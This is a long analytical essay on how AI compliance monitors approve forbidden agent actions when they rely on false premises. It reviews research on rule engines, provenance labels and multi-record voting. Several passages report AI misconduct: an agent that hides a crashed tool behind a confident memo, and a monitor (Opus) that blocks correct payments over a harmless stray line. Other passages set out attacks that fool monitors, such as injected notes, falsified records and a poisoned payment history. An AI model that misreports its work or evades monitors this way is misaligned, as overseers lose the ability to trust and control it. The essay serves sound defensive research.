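Neither company has published how often its reviewer approves a forbidden action because of a false premise. Their existing test sets couldn't easily supply that number, because someone would first have to find out the true facts behind each action, such as who owned the job or whether the "test" database was really in use, and then count the approvals that depended on getting those facts wrong. In the published results, both reviewers stop most actions that looked dangerous to the people who built the tests, and they rarely interrupt ordinary work. Those figures would look the same whether actions that seem routine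 because of a bad record were common or very rare.

### A false report that people believed

People can also miss a false premise. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a false report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

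Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials called the operation off. CNN's account relies on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

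People made the decisions that led to this failure, and no compliance monitor approved the operation. An analyst passed on a chatbot's answer, and others acted on it without asking where it came from. Reformatting the answer hid the fact that its central claim was unconfirmed, much as the summaries did in Hu's pipeline. Officials discovered the mistake only when they went back to the intelligence behind the report.

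## Do formal rule engines or provenance labels close the gap?

In most of the systems so far, a language model both reads the facts and applies the rule to them. Engineers have tried to improve on this by having a program apply the rule exactly, or by labelling each fact with its origin so that a monitor can judge how reliable it is. Neither method checks the facts against the underlying evidence, which is how officials discovered the mistake about the Chinese ship.

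### A proof about extracted facts

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, built a monitor that proves its verdicts. In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. FormalJudge checks the booking in four steps:

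1. A language model breaks the request into atomic facts, which are small questions such as what the trip costs and when the flight lands.
2. Ordinary code reads the answers that sit in structured fields of the transcript, and a language model supplies the rest.
3. The system writes the facts and requirements in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs. The requirements here are that the total is within the budget and that check-in is no earlier than arrival.
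4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, tests the requirements. The total of $750 is within $800, but 15 March is before 16 March, so the verdict is "unsafe".

The date formula is weaker than the request. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the day of arrival, but the formula only requires it to start no earlier than that. Z3 would therefore correctly prove that a stay from 20 March meets the formula, even though that booking is wrong.

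The proof also assumes that the facts are true. They enter the Dafny code as constants, such as `const tool_had_error: bool := true`, and the solver cannot check them. In the three-line argument that every compliance monitor uses, the solver makes the step to the conclusion certain but leaves the second line, "*F*", as doubtful as before.

Zhou and colleagues report that FormalJudge improves on ordinary language-model judges by an average of 16.6%. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, the gain over a plain prompt averaged about 9 percentage points on a benchmark of users' constraints, 16 on one of unsafe actions and 28 on one called Deceivers. In Deceivers, the researchers break an agent's tools and see whether it admits the failure. In one case, the PDF reader crashed and the agent still wrote a confident memo about the document. A plain judge rated the agent honest. FormalJudge flagged it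 using a short formula that checks whether a tool failed, the agent gave a substantive answer, and it disclosed no problem.

The transcript contains all three of those facts, which is probably why the gain is so large. If the tool had returned half a table and reported success, as in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, "a tool failed" would have been evaluated as false and this formula would have flagged nothing. The scoring on the other two benchmarks wouldn't reveal such misses either, because the correct labels came largely from frontier models that read the same transcripts. If a transcript misled all of them, a wrong verdict would have been scored as correct.

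It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the solver. Once the facts are constants, ordinary code can check a formula like the one above in one line. FormalJudge beat a judge that wrote its own checks in Python, but on Deceivers that judge's prompt listed only three things to check, while FormalJudge answered 15 questions. The gain may come more from asking better questions than from proving the answers consistent. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the steps where a language model breaks down the request or extracts the facts.

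### Rules compiled in advance

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) keeps the language model out of the live decision. Its compiler turns a written policy into rules once, before the agent starts work. Each rule specifies the tools it guards and a condition from a fixed, human-written list. For example, the airline policy's "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool while the cabin is basic economy.

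A language model proposes the rules, and many of them don't work. One required customers to authenticate before any action, which blocked the two lookup tools that authenticate them. The compiler therefore samples the rules five times, keeps those that appear in most samples, and runs simple checks on each. In a test without any of this filtering, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules didn't work.

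The finished gate decides in about three microseconds. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that "the user has approved this transfer" never reaches it. This is more reliable than telling a model to distrust such claims, which worked for only some of Hu's monitors. Missing facts need more care, because a missing fact blocks the action if the rule is written as a precondition but lets it through if the rule is written as a prohibition.

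Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, counting only calls that change a record:

| Benchmark | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate | Tasks completed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 32% before, 48% after |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 41% before, 48% after |

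In many of the original violations, the agent made a second change after the customer had said "yes" only once. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate drop to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the retail gain in the last column nearly disappears. Violations still fall substantially with the gate, and the agent also completes more of the airline work properly.

Exact rules avoid some factual errors that a model makes. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 159 of these calls. It disagreed with the hand-written rules on 77, and in 30 of those the transcript showed that the model had a plain fact wrong. For instance, it said bookings made 23 hours earlier were too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. A program doesn't make that mistake, but it repeats any error in its rules. The basic-economy rule, for example, also blocked customers who wanted a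 better cabin on the same flights, which the policy allows.

The gate and the hand-written rules rely on the same tool results. If the airline's database had listed the wrong cabin, the table would show no violation. A compiled refund rule would approve the refund for the misscanned parcel because its status is "received". It would do the same for every such parcel, whereas a language model might occasionally delay approval.

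### A satisfied rule and a wrong payment

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate with a banking policy they wrote for AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted instructions to try to hijack an agent. The policy allows payments only to recipients whom the account holder has named or who already appear in the transaction history. The attack success rate was 46.5% without the gate and zero across 288 attacks with it, although the agent tried to carry out the attacker's order in 122 of them.

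In eight of the 288 runs, however, money went to the wrong person. The planted text told the agent to send the attacker a payment that mentioned the account number of a friend who had recently shared a pizza with the user. The agent sent the money to the friend instead, or in one case to another past payee. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, such payments went through in 11 of 140 runs and totaled $41,250. Four of them were for $10,000 each, in a task where the user had only asked a question.

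Each recipient was in the history, so the recipient rule's premise was true. Yu and colleagues describe the payments as ones the policy permits, which is correct for that rule. But the policy also forbids any change that the account holder didn't request in their own messages. The gate's rule for this counts a payment as requested whenever the payee is already known, so the gate treated "The user requested this payment" as true when it was false. The false premise came from the gate's shortcut in defining "requested", not from a falsified record or a failed tool. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for that payment, but have not tested this.

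An attacker could also corrupt the history by sending the user a small unsolicited payment. The attacker would then be a known counterparty, and later transfers to the attacker's account would satisfy the rule. AgentDojo's attacks can edit text in existing records but can't create new ones, so the zero in 288 doesn't cover this case. A stricter policy might count only people the user has paid before as known, or require fresh confirmation.

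### Evidence that cannot rewrite the policy

Some decisions need a model because the facts arrive as free text. In *TrustJev*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a model that chooses among fixed options, such as "approve" and "manual review", and limits how much a customer's email can influence the choice. In their example, the policy is to approve service-fee refunds of up to $5 and send larger ones to manual review. An emailed request for $200 that includes "skip the checks" should still go to manual review.

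The model first gives each option *k* a score *a*ₖ from the policy and the list of options, without access to the email. It then adds a correction *r*ₖ based on the email:

*z*ₖ = *a*ₖ + *r*ₖ, where |*r*ₖ| ≤ β

The limit β also depends only on the policy and the options, so nothing in the email can raise it. The email can lower the leading option's score and raise another option's, each by at most β. If the leading option is ahead by more than 2β on the policy alone, no email can change which option ranks first.

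In Xu and colleagues' tests, this guarantee covered every case that the policy alone could settle and none of the cases that depended on facts. This is to be expected, because the guarantee applies only to decisions that no evidence can change. In the remaining cases, the model's resistance to attacks comes from training, and it is good. On a test of authorization rules, the model answered correctly under all 32 attacks for 95.77% of the source cases, compared with 80.98% for the best competitor.

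Training also teaches the model to change its answer when the facts change. When the researchers edited a fact so that the correct answer changed, the model was right both before and after the edit in about 98% of pairs. They define such edits as legitimate variations of the task, not attacks, which is sensible for a test of prompt injection. But a model trained this way would probably give the refund to a customer who invents a $3 service fee, and the better it is at using facts, the more reliably false ones will mislead it.

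The same paper shows how systems that extract facts and then apply exact rules can fail. On 581 versions of real security alerts with planted text, TrustJev classified 97.65% correctly, compared with 61.63% for a pipeline that extracted facts and then applied rules. The planted text could corrupt the extracted facts, which the rules then processed as designed. The extractor was evidently a very simple program, since the whole pipeline took less than a hundredth of a millisecond, so a language model might do much better. Still, Zhou and colleagues' claim that FormalJudge is immune to persuasion holds for the solver but not necessarily for the model that supplies its input.

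### Putting a number on doubt

A rule engine can assign probabilities to premises instead of treating each one as true or false. Solko-Breslin and colleagues do this to calculate how likely an action is to break the policy. In one example, an agent removes personal data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The action leaks data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

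If the three events are independent, the calculation is:

- A is sensitive and the redaction fails: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Either route leaks data: 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the events may be linked. In the worst case, the tool fails only on files like A, so the first route is as likely as the failure, at 0.1. The two routes also never occur together, so their probabilities add up to 0.3. A company that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would block this one based on the worst-case figure and allow it based on the other. The gap can be much wider. Running the same redaction tool twice on one file cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 1% if the runs are independent, but leaves it at 10% if the tool misses the same data both times.

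Finding the exact worst case takes too long for complicated tasks, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that may overstate the risk but never understates it. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average on two sets of agent tasks. On one set, with a risk limit of 20%, it blocked every action above the limit and nothing else, while a method that assumed independence caught only 60% of those actions. However, the researchers generated the input probabilities at random and took the correct answers from an exact calculation on the same numbers. The test therefore shows that the arithmetic works, but not whether any file really contained personal data.

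Suppose an audit of the shop finds that 1% of "received" entries are wrong. Every refund based on a "received" entry then carries a 1% risk of error. The shop pays all of these refunds if the risk limit is 5%, including those for misscanned parcels, and none if the limit is 0.5%. Because the risk estimate is the same for every refund, it can't be used to identify the bad ones. The estimate is more useful when one action depends on several doubtful facts. If ten premises are each 1% likely to be wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. Over a long task, these risks can add up until the worst-case estimate approaches 100% and the monitor blocks everything.

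### Labels that say where a claim came from

Hu's proposed remedy for lost caveats is a structured verification status, kept as data beside the claim. For the return, it might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | The return for order 4821 has arrived |
| Source | Warehouse scan, 14:02 |
| Verified by | Nobody |

This only helps if ordinary software, not a model, writes the last two fields and carries them from step to step. NOMOS already handles one kind of status this way. Its gate records a customer's "yes" from the customer's own message and cancels it after one attempt. In one run, the booking tool rejected a badly formatted call and the agent retried without telling the customer. The gate blocked the retry because the customer had not agreed again.

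With such a record, the shop could require someone other than the agent to verify the return. The monitor could then at least distinguish returns that someone had checked from those that no one had. But the source field for the misscanned parcel would be accurate, since a warehouse scan did produce the entry. If a supervisor then "verified" the entry by opening the same screen, it would be labeled as verified even though the claim was still false.

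### Choosing between actions by provenance

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses provenance to choose between the agent's proposed action and an alternative, such as a refusal or another way of doing the task. In one example, a user wants a bill paid to account B, but the bill includes a line directing the money to account C. The bill may supply the amount, but only the user may decide who gets the money. A monitor that only blocks the transfer to C leaves the bill unpaid, while PROVISO can choose a transfer to B instead.

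The system tags each piece of text with its role: trusted (the user's request and the company's policy), external (whatever the agent reads while working), proposed action, or alternative. The network therefore receives a different input for the same sentence depending on whether the user wrote it or a tool returned it. It learns from past outcomes which action is likely to be safe and useful, without anyone programming in the rule about amounts and recipients.

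| Task | PROVISO | Strongest comparable defence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious add-ons (F1) | 85.8 | 72.0 |
| Detecting unsafe tool calls (F1) | 99.1 | 92.1 |
| Harmless tasks completed while screening for misuse | 100% | 82.5% |
| Tasks completed under prompt injection | 85.4% | 83.4% |
| Prompt injections that succeeded | 0.28% | 3.46% |

F1 is a score out of 100 that rewards both catching bad cases and avoiding false alarms. The last two rows both compare PROVISO with the defence SecAlign. A different defence let through slightly fewer injections (0.20%) but completed fewer tasks.

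These are strong results, but Yan and colleagues trained a separate version of PROVISO for each benchmark and did not test attacks designed against it. It is also hard to tell how much the provenance tags contribute, because the main component tests change other parts of the system and leave the tags in place. A simpler network of the same size, given the same tagged text, scored only 48.6 on malicious add-ons, so the tags are not enough on their own.

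One of those tests involves conflicting evidence. The user authorizes an invoice, and in a quarter of cases the ledger links and payment notes that the agent reads disagree with it. When the researchers turned off the network's second pass over the evidence, its success rate fell from 88.5% to 78.5%, and the drop was about 13 points larger in the conflicting cases than in the others. The network evidently uses disagreement between sources. But the test fixes in advance that the user's side is correct, so the network never has to work out which source is right.

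Provenance labels can catch a forged invoice that swaps the bank account, because the new account conflicts with the one the user named. If the invoice instead bills $1,270 for a $127 order, the labels miss the lie because the amount is supposed to come from the invoice.

### Integrity levels and audits

In 1977 Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation proposed a computer security model that gives programs and data integrity levels. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data from a lower level or write to a higher one, so unreliable data can't flow into reliable records. An agent trusted to issue refunds could not read a customer's email, because the email would have a lower level. In a looser version, the agent could read the email, but its level would then drop and it could no longer issue the refund.

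Yu and colleagues' results suggest how much such strictness can disrupt ordinary work. On a workplace-messaging benchmark, their gate let agents act only on people, channels and links that the user had named. It stopped every attack, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3% because much of that work involves following links that colleagues have posted. On the banking benchmark, the gate blocked payment of a genuine bill because it checked only where the account number came from, and the number, though correct, appeared only in the bill.

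David Clark and David Wilson modeled their 1987 scheme for protecting records on business accounting. Only certified procedures may change protected records, and they must validate or reject anything that arrives from outside. A separate integrity verification procedure tests whether the records are in order, as an auditor does by confirming that the books balance and match the outside world. Clark and Wilson noted that computers usually have no sensors to check that match. Businesses check it indirectly, by having different people order the goods, record their arrival, record the invoice and authorize the payment.

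A formal rule engine, like a certified procedure, gives the same verdict on the same facts every time, and a plea in a customer's email can't change it. A provenance label records whether the clerk, the customer or the agent supplied the word "received". Neither checks whether the parcels actually arrived, which an auditor in the shop would do by going to the shelf and counting them.

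## How can a monitor check an action against independent records?

A shop can't send someone to check the shelf before every refund. Businesses had the same problem with suppliers' invoices long before AI agents existed, and they dealt with it by comparing records that different people had written.

### What accountants do

Before paying a supplier, a company usually does a three-way match. Averkamp's *What is the three-way match?* describes this as comparing the supplier's invoice with two documents that the company wrote itself: the purchase order, which lists what it asked for, and the receiving report, which lists what arrived. In an example from AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process*, a company that needs ten toner cartridges schedules the payment only if the details in all three documents agree. A supplier who delivered eight cartridges but billed for ten would also need a false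 receiving report, which the supplier doesn't write.

The match relies on the division of work that Clark and Wilson described. If one employee did everything, all three documents would depend on that person's word. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, therefore tells managers to consider separating three duties: authorizing a transaction, holding the assets and keeping the accounts. GAO also notes in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* that separating duties can't rule out fraud, because two employees may collude. Giving an AI agent permission to edit both the order and the receipt would remove the separation without any collusion.

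A three-way match of quantities and prices would miss an invoice that is correct except for a swapped bank account. Companies guard against this by keeping suppliers' bank details in a record that the person requesting the payment can't edit, and by confirming any change separately. They also compare their books with outside data, such as bank statements. Before paying anyone, US agencies can search several databases, including death records, through a portal called Do Not Pay.

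When the facts are in matching fields, ordinary software already does much of this checking without a language model. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* explains how to make an accounting system require approval for invoices with discrepancies. An audit checklist from the University of Toledo includes checks for whether the system automatically approves invoices when all three documents match exactly, and whether it flags deliveries that have gone too long without an invoice.

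### Checking the refund for order 4821

The shop that received the wrong parcel had only one status field. Suppose it can now also read the carrier's tracking data. A monitor could check the refund as follows:

1. **Extract the premise.** The rule requires that the return for order 4821 has arrived. The monitor takes this condition from the policy, because the agent's explanation might leave it out.
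2. **Find an independent record.** The carrier's data comes from a driver's scan, and the agent can't edit it.
3. **Look up the right entry.** The monitor uses the tracking number that the shop printed on the return label. If the agent supplied the number, it could belong to a different parcel that really was delivered.
4. **Compare.** A program can compare identifiers, dates and amounts. A language model may have to read anything written as prose.
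5. **Decide.** If the records agree, the monitor approves. If they conflict, it asks a person. If there is no second record, the shop's policy has to say whether to block or ask.

In this case the warehouse status is "received", but the carrier has no record of collecting a parcel with that label. One of the two is misleading, and comparing them doesn't reveal which one. The clerk may have scanned the wrong parcel, or the customer may have returned the item in person. The mismatch gives staff a reason to check the shelf, which they have to do only for refunds where the records disagree.

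Most of the judges that Shah and colleagues tested rarely used an option to report a conflict, so it is safer to have a program detect a mismatch between the action and the records and escalate it to a person than to rely on the model to do so.

### How much a second record helps

Suppose each record is wrong about 1% of parcels. If the errors are independent, the chance that both records are wrong about a given parcel is 1% × 1% = 0.01%.

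Now suppose a tenth of each record's errors have a shared cause, such as a return label stuck on the wrong box, which misleads both the driver and the clerk. That cause makes both records wrong for 0.1% of parcels. Each record's remaining errors affect about 0.9% of parcels, and by chance they coincide in about 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.008% of cases. The total is:

P(both wrong) ≈ 0.1% + 0.008% ≈ 0.11%

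This is about 11 times the figure for independent errors, even though nine tenths of the errors have separate causes. Adding a third record hardly helps if the same cause affects it too, because the chance that all three are wrong remains at least 0.1%.

The next table extends the example to false blocks. It assumes that a record is as likely to miss a parcel that arrived as to show one that didn't, that any shared cause affects every record, and that the shop blocks whenever a rule isn't met.

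| Records that must show the parcel | False approvals: independent / a tenth shared | False blocks: independent / a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| Both of two | 0.01% / 0.11% | 1.99% / 1.89% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% / 0.12% | 0.03% / 0.12% |
| All three | 0.0001% / 0.10% | 2.97% / 2.78% |

Requiring both of two records to confirm a refund nearly doubles the false blocks, because an error in either one stops a valid refund. Requiring any two of three keeps both false blocks and false approvals low. These figures cover only chance errors, but an attacker can falsify a record deliberately and may also try to influence the monitors that read it.

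### Twelve monitors and three records

Zanolini tested what happens to a group of monitors under attack when each monitor reads different records. Of the AI monitor designs Zanolini reviewed, only one gave different monitors different evidence, while the rest showed each monitor the agent's whole transcript.

In the test, an agent proposed to pay a supplier and attached a note justifying the payment. The user's request named the supplier but not the amount or the account, so a monitor had to find both in one of three records: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, or the supplier's online portal. Four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) each checked payments against each record separately, making twelve monitors. Every monitor read the request, the payment details, the agent's note and its one record. All the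 suppliers and payments were fictional.

The attacker could write in the agent's note, which all twelve monitors read, or tamper with one record, which only four of them read, or do both. Some attacks tried to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others tried to get a correct one blocked. Without the second kind, a rule that requires approval from nearly every monitor would look excellent, because the test would not measure how easily an attacker can stop legitimate payments.

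With no attack, none of the monitors approved any of 20 fraudulent payments, and none blocked more than 3 of 20 correct ones. With the first version of the prompt, the Llama monitor that read the accounting record had approved 6 of 20 fraudulent payments while reporting that the amounts matched. Zanolini revised the prompt before running any attacks, but acknowledges that the revision is probably part of the reason the later results on fraud look so clean.

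Zanolini pre-registered the study, writing down the hypotheses and pass criteria before querying the models. The first hypothesis failed. In a pilot with 2,200 test cases, Zanolini listed every set of monitors that some attack could fool, regardless of how it fooled them. Two of those sets together included all twelve monitors, which in the classical theory means that no approval rule can be reliable. Zanolini then stopped the planned larger study, as a criterion fixed in advance required.

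The pilot data suggested that the theory had wrongly combined two different kinds of failure. Zanolini therefore wrote new predictions that treated them separately, and tested them on new payments and new attacks, with 6,560 cases and 111,752 verdicts. The two kinds of attack did behave differently:

- **Getting fraud approved.** Every attack that reliably worked did so through one record and fooled only monitors that read it. The most successful text in the agent's note got its target to approve 8.3% of the frauds it was tried on.
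- **Getting correct payments blocked.** A misleading note from the agent could fool monitors on all three records at once, and the largest sets contained eight to ten of the twelve. Of 38 notes aimed at particular models, all 38 made Ministral block at least half of the correct payments. Seventeen did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma, the smallest of the four.

Hiding the agent's note from the monitors removed nearly all of the second effect. With the note hidden, no attack raised a model's false-block rate more than five percentage points above normal.

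Part of the first result follows from the design, because a falsified invoice can't mislead a monitor that never reads it. The experiment also showed that the agent's note, which every monitor read, almost never persuaded a monitor to approve a fraud.

### Why strong models fail together

Zanolini then gave 340 of the pilot's cases to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, with each model reading each of the three records in turn. These runs were not pre-registered. Argon approved all 47 fraudulent payments that matched a falsified record when it read that record, but none when it read either of the two genuine records (94 verdicts). Opus and Astra gave the same verdicts on these frauds. Rerunning 100 of the cases with Opus and Astra at their highest reasoning settings changed nothing.

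The account and amount in the payment did match the record, so the models hadn't reasoned badly. Ten frontier models reading that record would all approve the payment, and a company that counted their approvals as ten independent opinions would be far too confident.

Stronger models helped against attempts to block correct payments, though size alone didn't guarantee it. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger than the four small models, blocked 45% of correct payments when the agent's note contained an attack, even though the attacks had been designed for other models. Opus and Astra resisted all of these notes. Zanolini also spent about $76 on attacks tailored to Opus. On new payments, Opus approved none of the frauds in 640 verdicts and blocked correct payments in 11 of another 640. A better-funded or more inventive attacker might succeed more often.

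### Counting sources instead of votes

No approval threshold for a vote among the twelve monitors protects against both a falsified record and a misleading note. One falsified record can produce four approvals for a fraud, so the threshold must be at least five. But a note that persuades eight to ten monitors to block a correct payment leaves only two to four approvals, so the vote blocks the payment.

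Zanolini's rule instead approves a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different records between them. Four approvals from monitors that read only the same falsified invoice don't satisfy this rule. After one of the blocking attacks, correct payments had only three approvals left: one from Llama reading the portal, one from Gemma reading the portal, and one from Gemma reading the accounting record. Those approvals cover two records, so the payments still go through.

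Zanolini tuned the voting rules on half of the attacks and tested every rule on the other half:

| Approval rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Best voting rule (votes weighted by accuracy) | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 monitors | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 monitors | 0% | 99.3% |

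The source rule blocked 6.5 percentage points fewer correct payments than the best vote (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8 points), in a comparison that was pre-registered and passed. Almost every payment in the test was under attack, so any sensible rule would block far fewer correct payments on an ordinary day at a company.

The advantage was smaller in a harder test, where the tuning data contained no attacks designed for one of the four models. It ranged from 3.6 to 5.3 points, and in three of the four versions it fell below 5 points, Zanolini's threshold for a worthwhile difference. The advantage grew when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack against each rule. The source rule then blocked 10% of correct payments, compared with 60% for the weighted vote and 100% for the majority.

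The few frauds that passed the source rule did so because a record was falsified and one other monitor made a mistake. A stricter version, designed to withstand one such mistake, approved no frauds but blocked 13.2% of correct payments. Zanolini had predicted that it would raise the share of correct payments blocked by at most two percentage points.

With Opus and Astra as the monitors, a majority vote and the source rule both made no errors on the held-out attacks. These models ignored the blocking notes, so the only remaining threat was one bad record, and two thirds of the monitors were reading the other two. Requiring every monitor to approve still blocked 31% of correct payments. For strong models, then, most of the protection comes from giving them different records. Counting sources works better than a good voting rule when an attacker can get some, but not all, of the monitors to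 block.

### The worst-case test and its repair

A low average error rate doesn't rule out a single attack that defeats the rule. To test for one, Zanolini derived a condition that any group of monitors has to meet. Let *M* be all the monitors, *A* any set that one attack can get to approve a fraud, and *R* any set that one attack can get to block a correct payment. A rule that is right in every case exists only if no such pair covers the whole group:

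*A* ∪ *R* ≠ *M*

The reason takes three steps:

1. Suppose an attack makes the monitors in *R* block a correct payment. Only the monitors outside *R* approve it, so a rule that never blocks correct payments must accept their approval as enough.
2. If *A* and *R* together cover all of *M*, every monitor outside *R* belongs to *A*. Another attack can therefore make exactly those monitors approve a fraud while the rest reject it.
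3. The rule receives the same verdicts in both cases, but it should approve the first payment and refuse the second.

This is the problem of the misscanned parcel again, except that the ambiguous evidence is now a set of verdicts instead of a transcript.

Zanolini predicted that the twelve monitors would meet the condition, and they didn't. Six notes designed to break the condition had failed, but another note, aimed at Gemma, fooled ten monitors into blocking. The two that still approved were Qwen and Gemma reading the invoice. A falsified invoice could make the same two monitors approve a fraud, so no rule that uses only the twelve verdicts can handle both cases. Zanolini reports the failed prediction as a negative result, as the plan had specified.

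Zanolini had also planned the repair in advance. It added a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares the payment's fields with the accounting record. The engine doesn't interpret prose, so a note can't change its result. Under the attack that defeated the original group, the approvals came from the two invoice readers and the rule engine, which together covered two records. The expanded group met the condition, and the source rule's false blocks fell to 0.6%, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. In a simple majority vote, ten misled models would have outvoted the engine.

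The rule engine still depends on its record. If a note persuaded all twelve models to reject a payment, the engine would be the only approver, and the source rule would block the payment. To withstand an attacker who can falsify *b* records and persuade every model, the company needs 2*b* + 1 rule engines on independent records. If the attacker can falsify one record, the company needs three engines, so that two still approve a correct payment and at most one approves a fraudulent one.

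Zanolini concedes that such a company wouldn't need language models for this task. Language models become useful when a program can't compare fields, either because the record is an e-mail or a web page, or because the decision concerns a contract clause or a code change.

### When a monitor is too careful

In the tailored attacks on Opus, Zanolini also happened to find that the 11 correct payments Opus blocked all had the same stray line in the invoice e-mail. The line gave no instruction but suggested that someone had tried to alter the message. In a follow-up, Opus blocked 30% of correct payments with this line, even though it reported that every field matched, and none with a neutral line. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 blocked none of the correct payments.

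The test counts these as false blocks, but a careful accountant might hold such an invoice too. An attacker could exploit this caution to stop legitimate payments. Zanolini considers a setup in which a rule engine reads the accounting record, two models read the invoice and the portal, and each model refuses 30% of correct payments. If the refusals are independent, both models refuse 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of correct payments, so the source rule lets 91% through. Requiring all three to approve would let through 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

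The 91% figure assumes the two refusals are independent, as did the figures for the two parcel records. If the same model reads both records and reacts to the same kind of payment in both, it could refuse both 30% of the time, and only 70% of payments would go through.

### A reviewer that runs the code

A monitor can sometimes create a new record instead of looking one up, for example by running a program to see what happens. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built a code reviewer that does this. The reviewer comments on proposed changes to a program and is separate from the Auto-review system that approves an agent's commands.

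Most earlier AI reviewers received only the diff, which shows the lines that a change adds or removes, and perhaps some surrounding code. A change can look correct in the diff and still break code elsewhere. For example, it might make a function return prices in cents instead of dollars, while the refund code in another file still expects dollars. A reviewer that approves this change relies on the premise that nothing else depends on the old behaviour, which it can't check from the diff alone.

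OpenAI let a GPT-5 reviewer read a project's entire code repository and run programs. The reviewer caught a larger share of the critical problems, and a larger share of its comments were correct. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further. Experienced engineers judged the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025).

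Improving both at once is notable because instructions alone usually improve one and worsen the other. A reviewer told to report everything it suspects finds more bugs but also raises more false alarms, while one told to report only what it is sure of does the opposite. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, warning labels on a faulty record had a similar drawback. New evidence can improve both because it helps a reviewer tell good changes from bad ones. OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

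The reviewer was soon in heavy use. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. These figures show how people responded to it:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Comments within OpenAI that led the author to change the code | 52.7% |
| Changes written entirely by Codex in the cloud that received comments | 36% |
| Comments on those changes that led to a code change | 46% |
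| Comments on human-written changes that led to a code change | 53% |

About half of the comments were useful enough to act on, which is good for an automated reviewer. But the table doesn't measure how much access to the repository helped or how many bugs the reviewer missed. Engineers at the delivery company DoorDash point out that such acceptance rates cover only the comments a reviewer makes, and use the author's reaction to determine whether each comment is correct. If the author and the reviewer share a false belief about the code, the reviewer makes no comment about it, so the acceptance rate doesn't reflect the error.

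The reviewer and the coding agent are also the same underlying model, so they may share misunderstandings. Running the code helps because the output depends on what the program does, not on how either of them interprets it. This helps less if the agent also wrote the tests, because an agent that misreads a requirement can build the same mistake into the program and the test, and the test will pass. OpenAI recommends using its reviewer in addition to human review, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

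### Facts with no second record

Some premises have only one source, so a monitor can't check them by searching company databases. If a customer says that a vase arrived broken, the shop may have no record of its condition. If a user tells an agent to "clean up" a folder, only the user knows whether that includes last year's drafts.

It may be possible to create the missing record before acting. The shop can ask for a photograph of the vase, and the agent can ask the user to confirm the list of files. The photograph is better evidence than a bare claim, but it still comes from the customer, so it is less independent than an inspection after the vase comes back. If no better evidence is available, the company must choose between trusting the single source and refusing the action. A monitor can apply that choice consistently, but it can't make the source more reliable.

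### Records that copy one another

If a warehouse scan has a 1% chance of being wrong and three other systems copy it, the chance that all four entries are wrong is still 1%. Multiplying four separate error rates would give 0.000001%, but that calculation assumes the errors are independent. Zanolini therefore counts records that share an upstream feed as a single source.

Two records can agree almost all the time because both are accurate or because one copies the other. Checking entries that the shop already knows to be wrong can help distinguish these cases. If the second record usually repeats the first one's mistakes, it provides little independent evidence. The shop can also trace each entry back to the person or device that created it, and repeat this whenever somebody connects two previously separate systems.

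The records in Zanolini's experiment were independent by design. In a real company, the invoice and the supplier's portal both come from the supplier. Someone who broke into the supplier's systems could change the bank account in both, and the payment would then match two records. If a clerk had also copied the new account from the invoice into the accounting system, it would match all three. This is why the accountants' practice of confirming new bank details separately matters so much. A call to a phone number already on file gives the company evidence that the intruder may not control.

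### Requests that match every record

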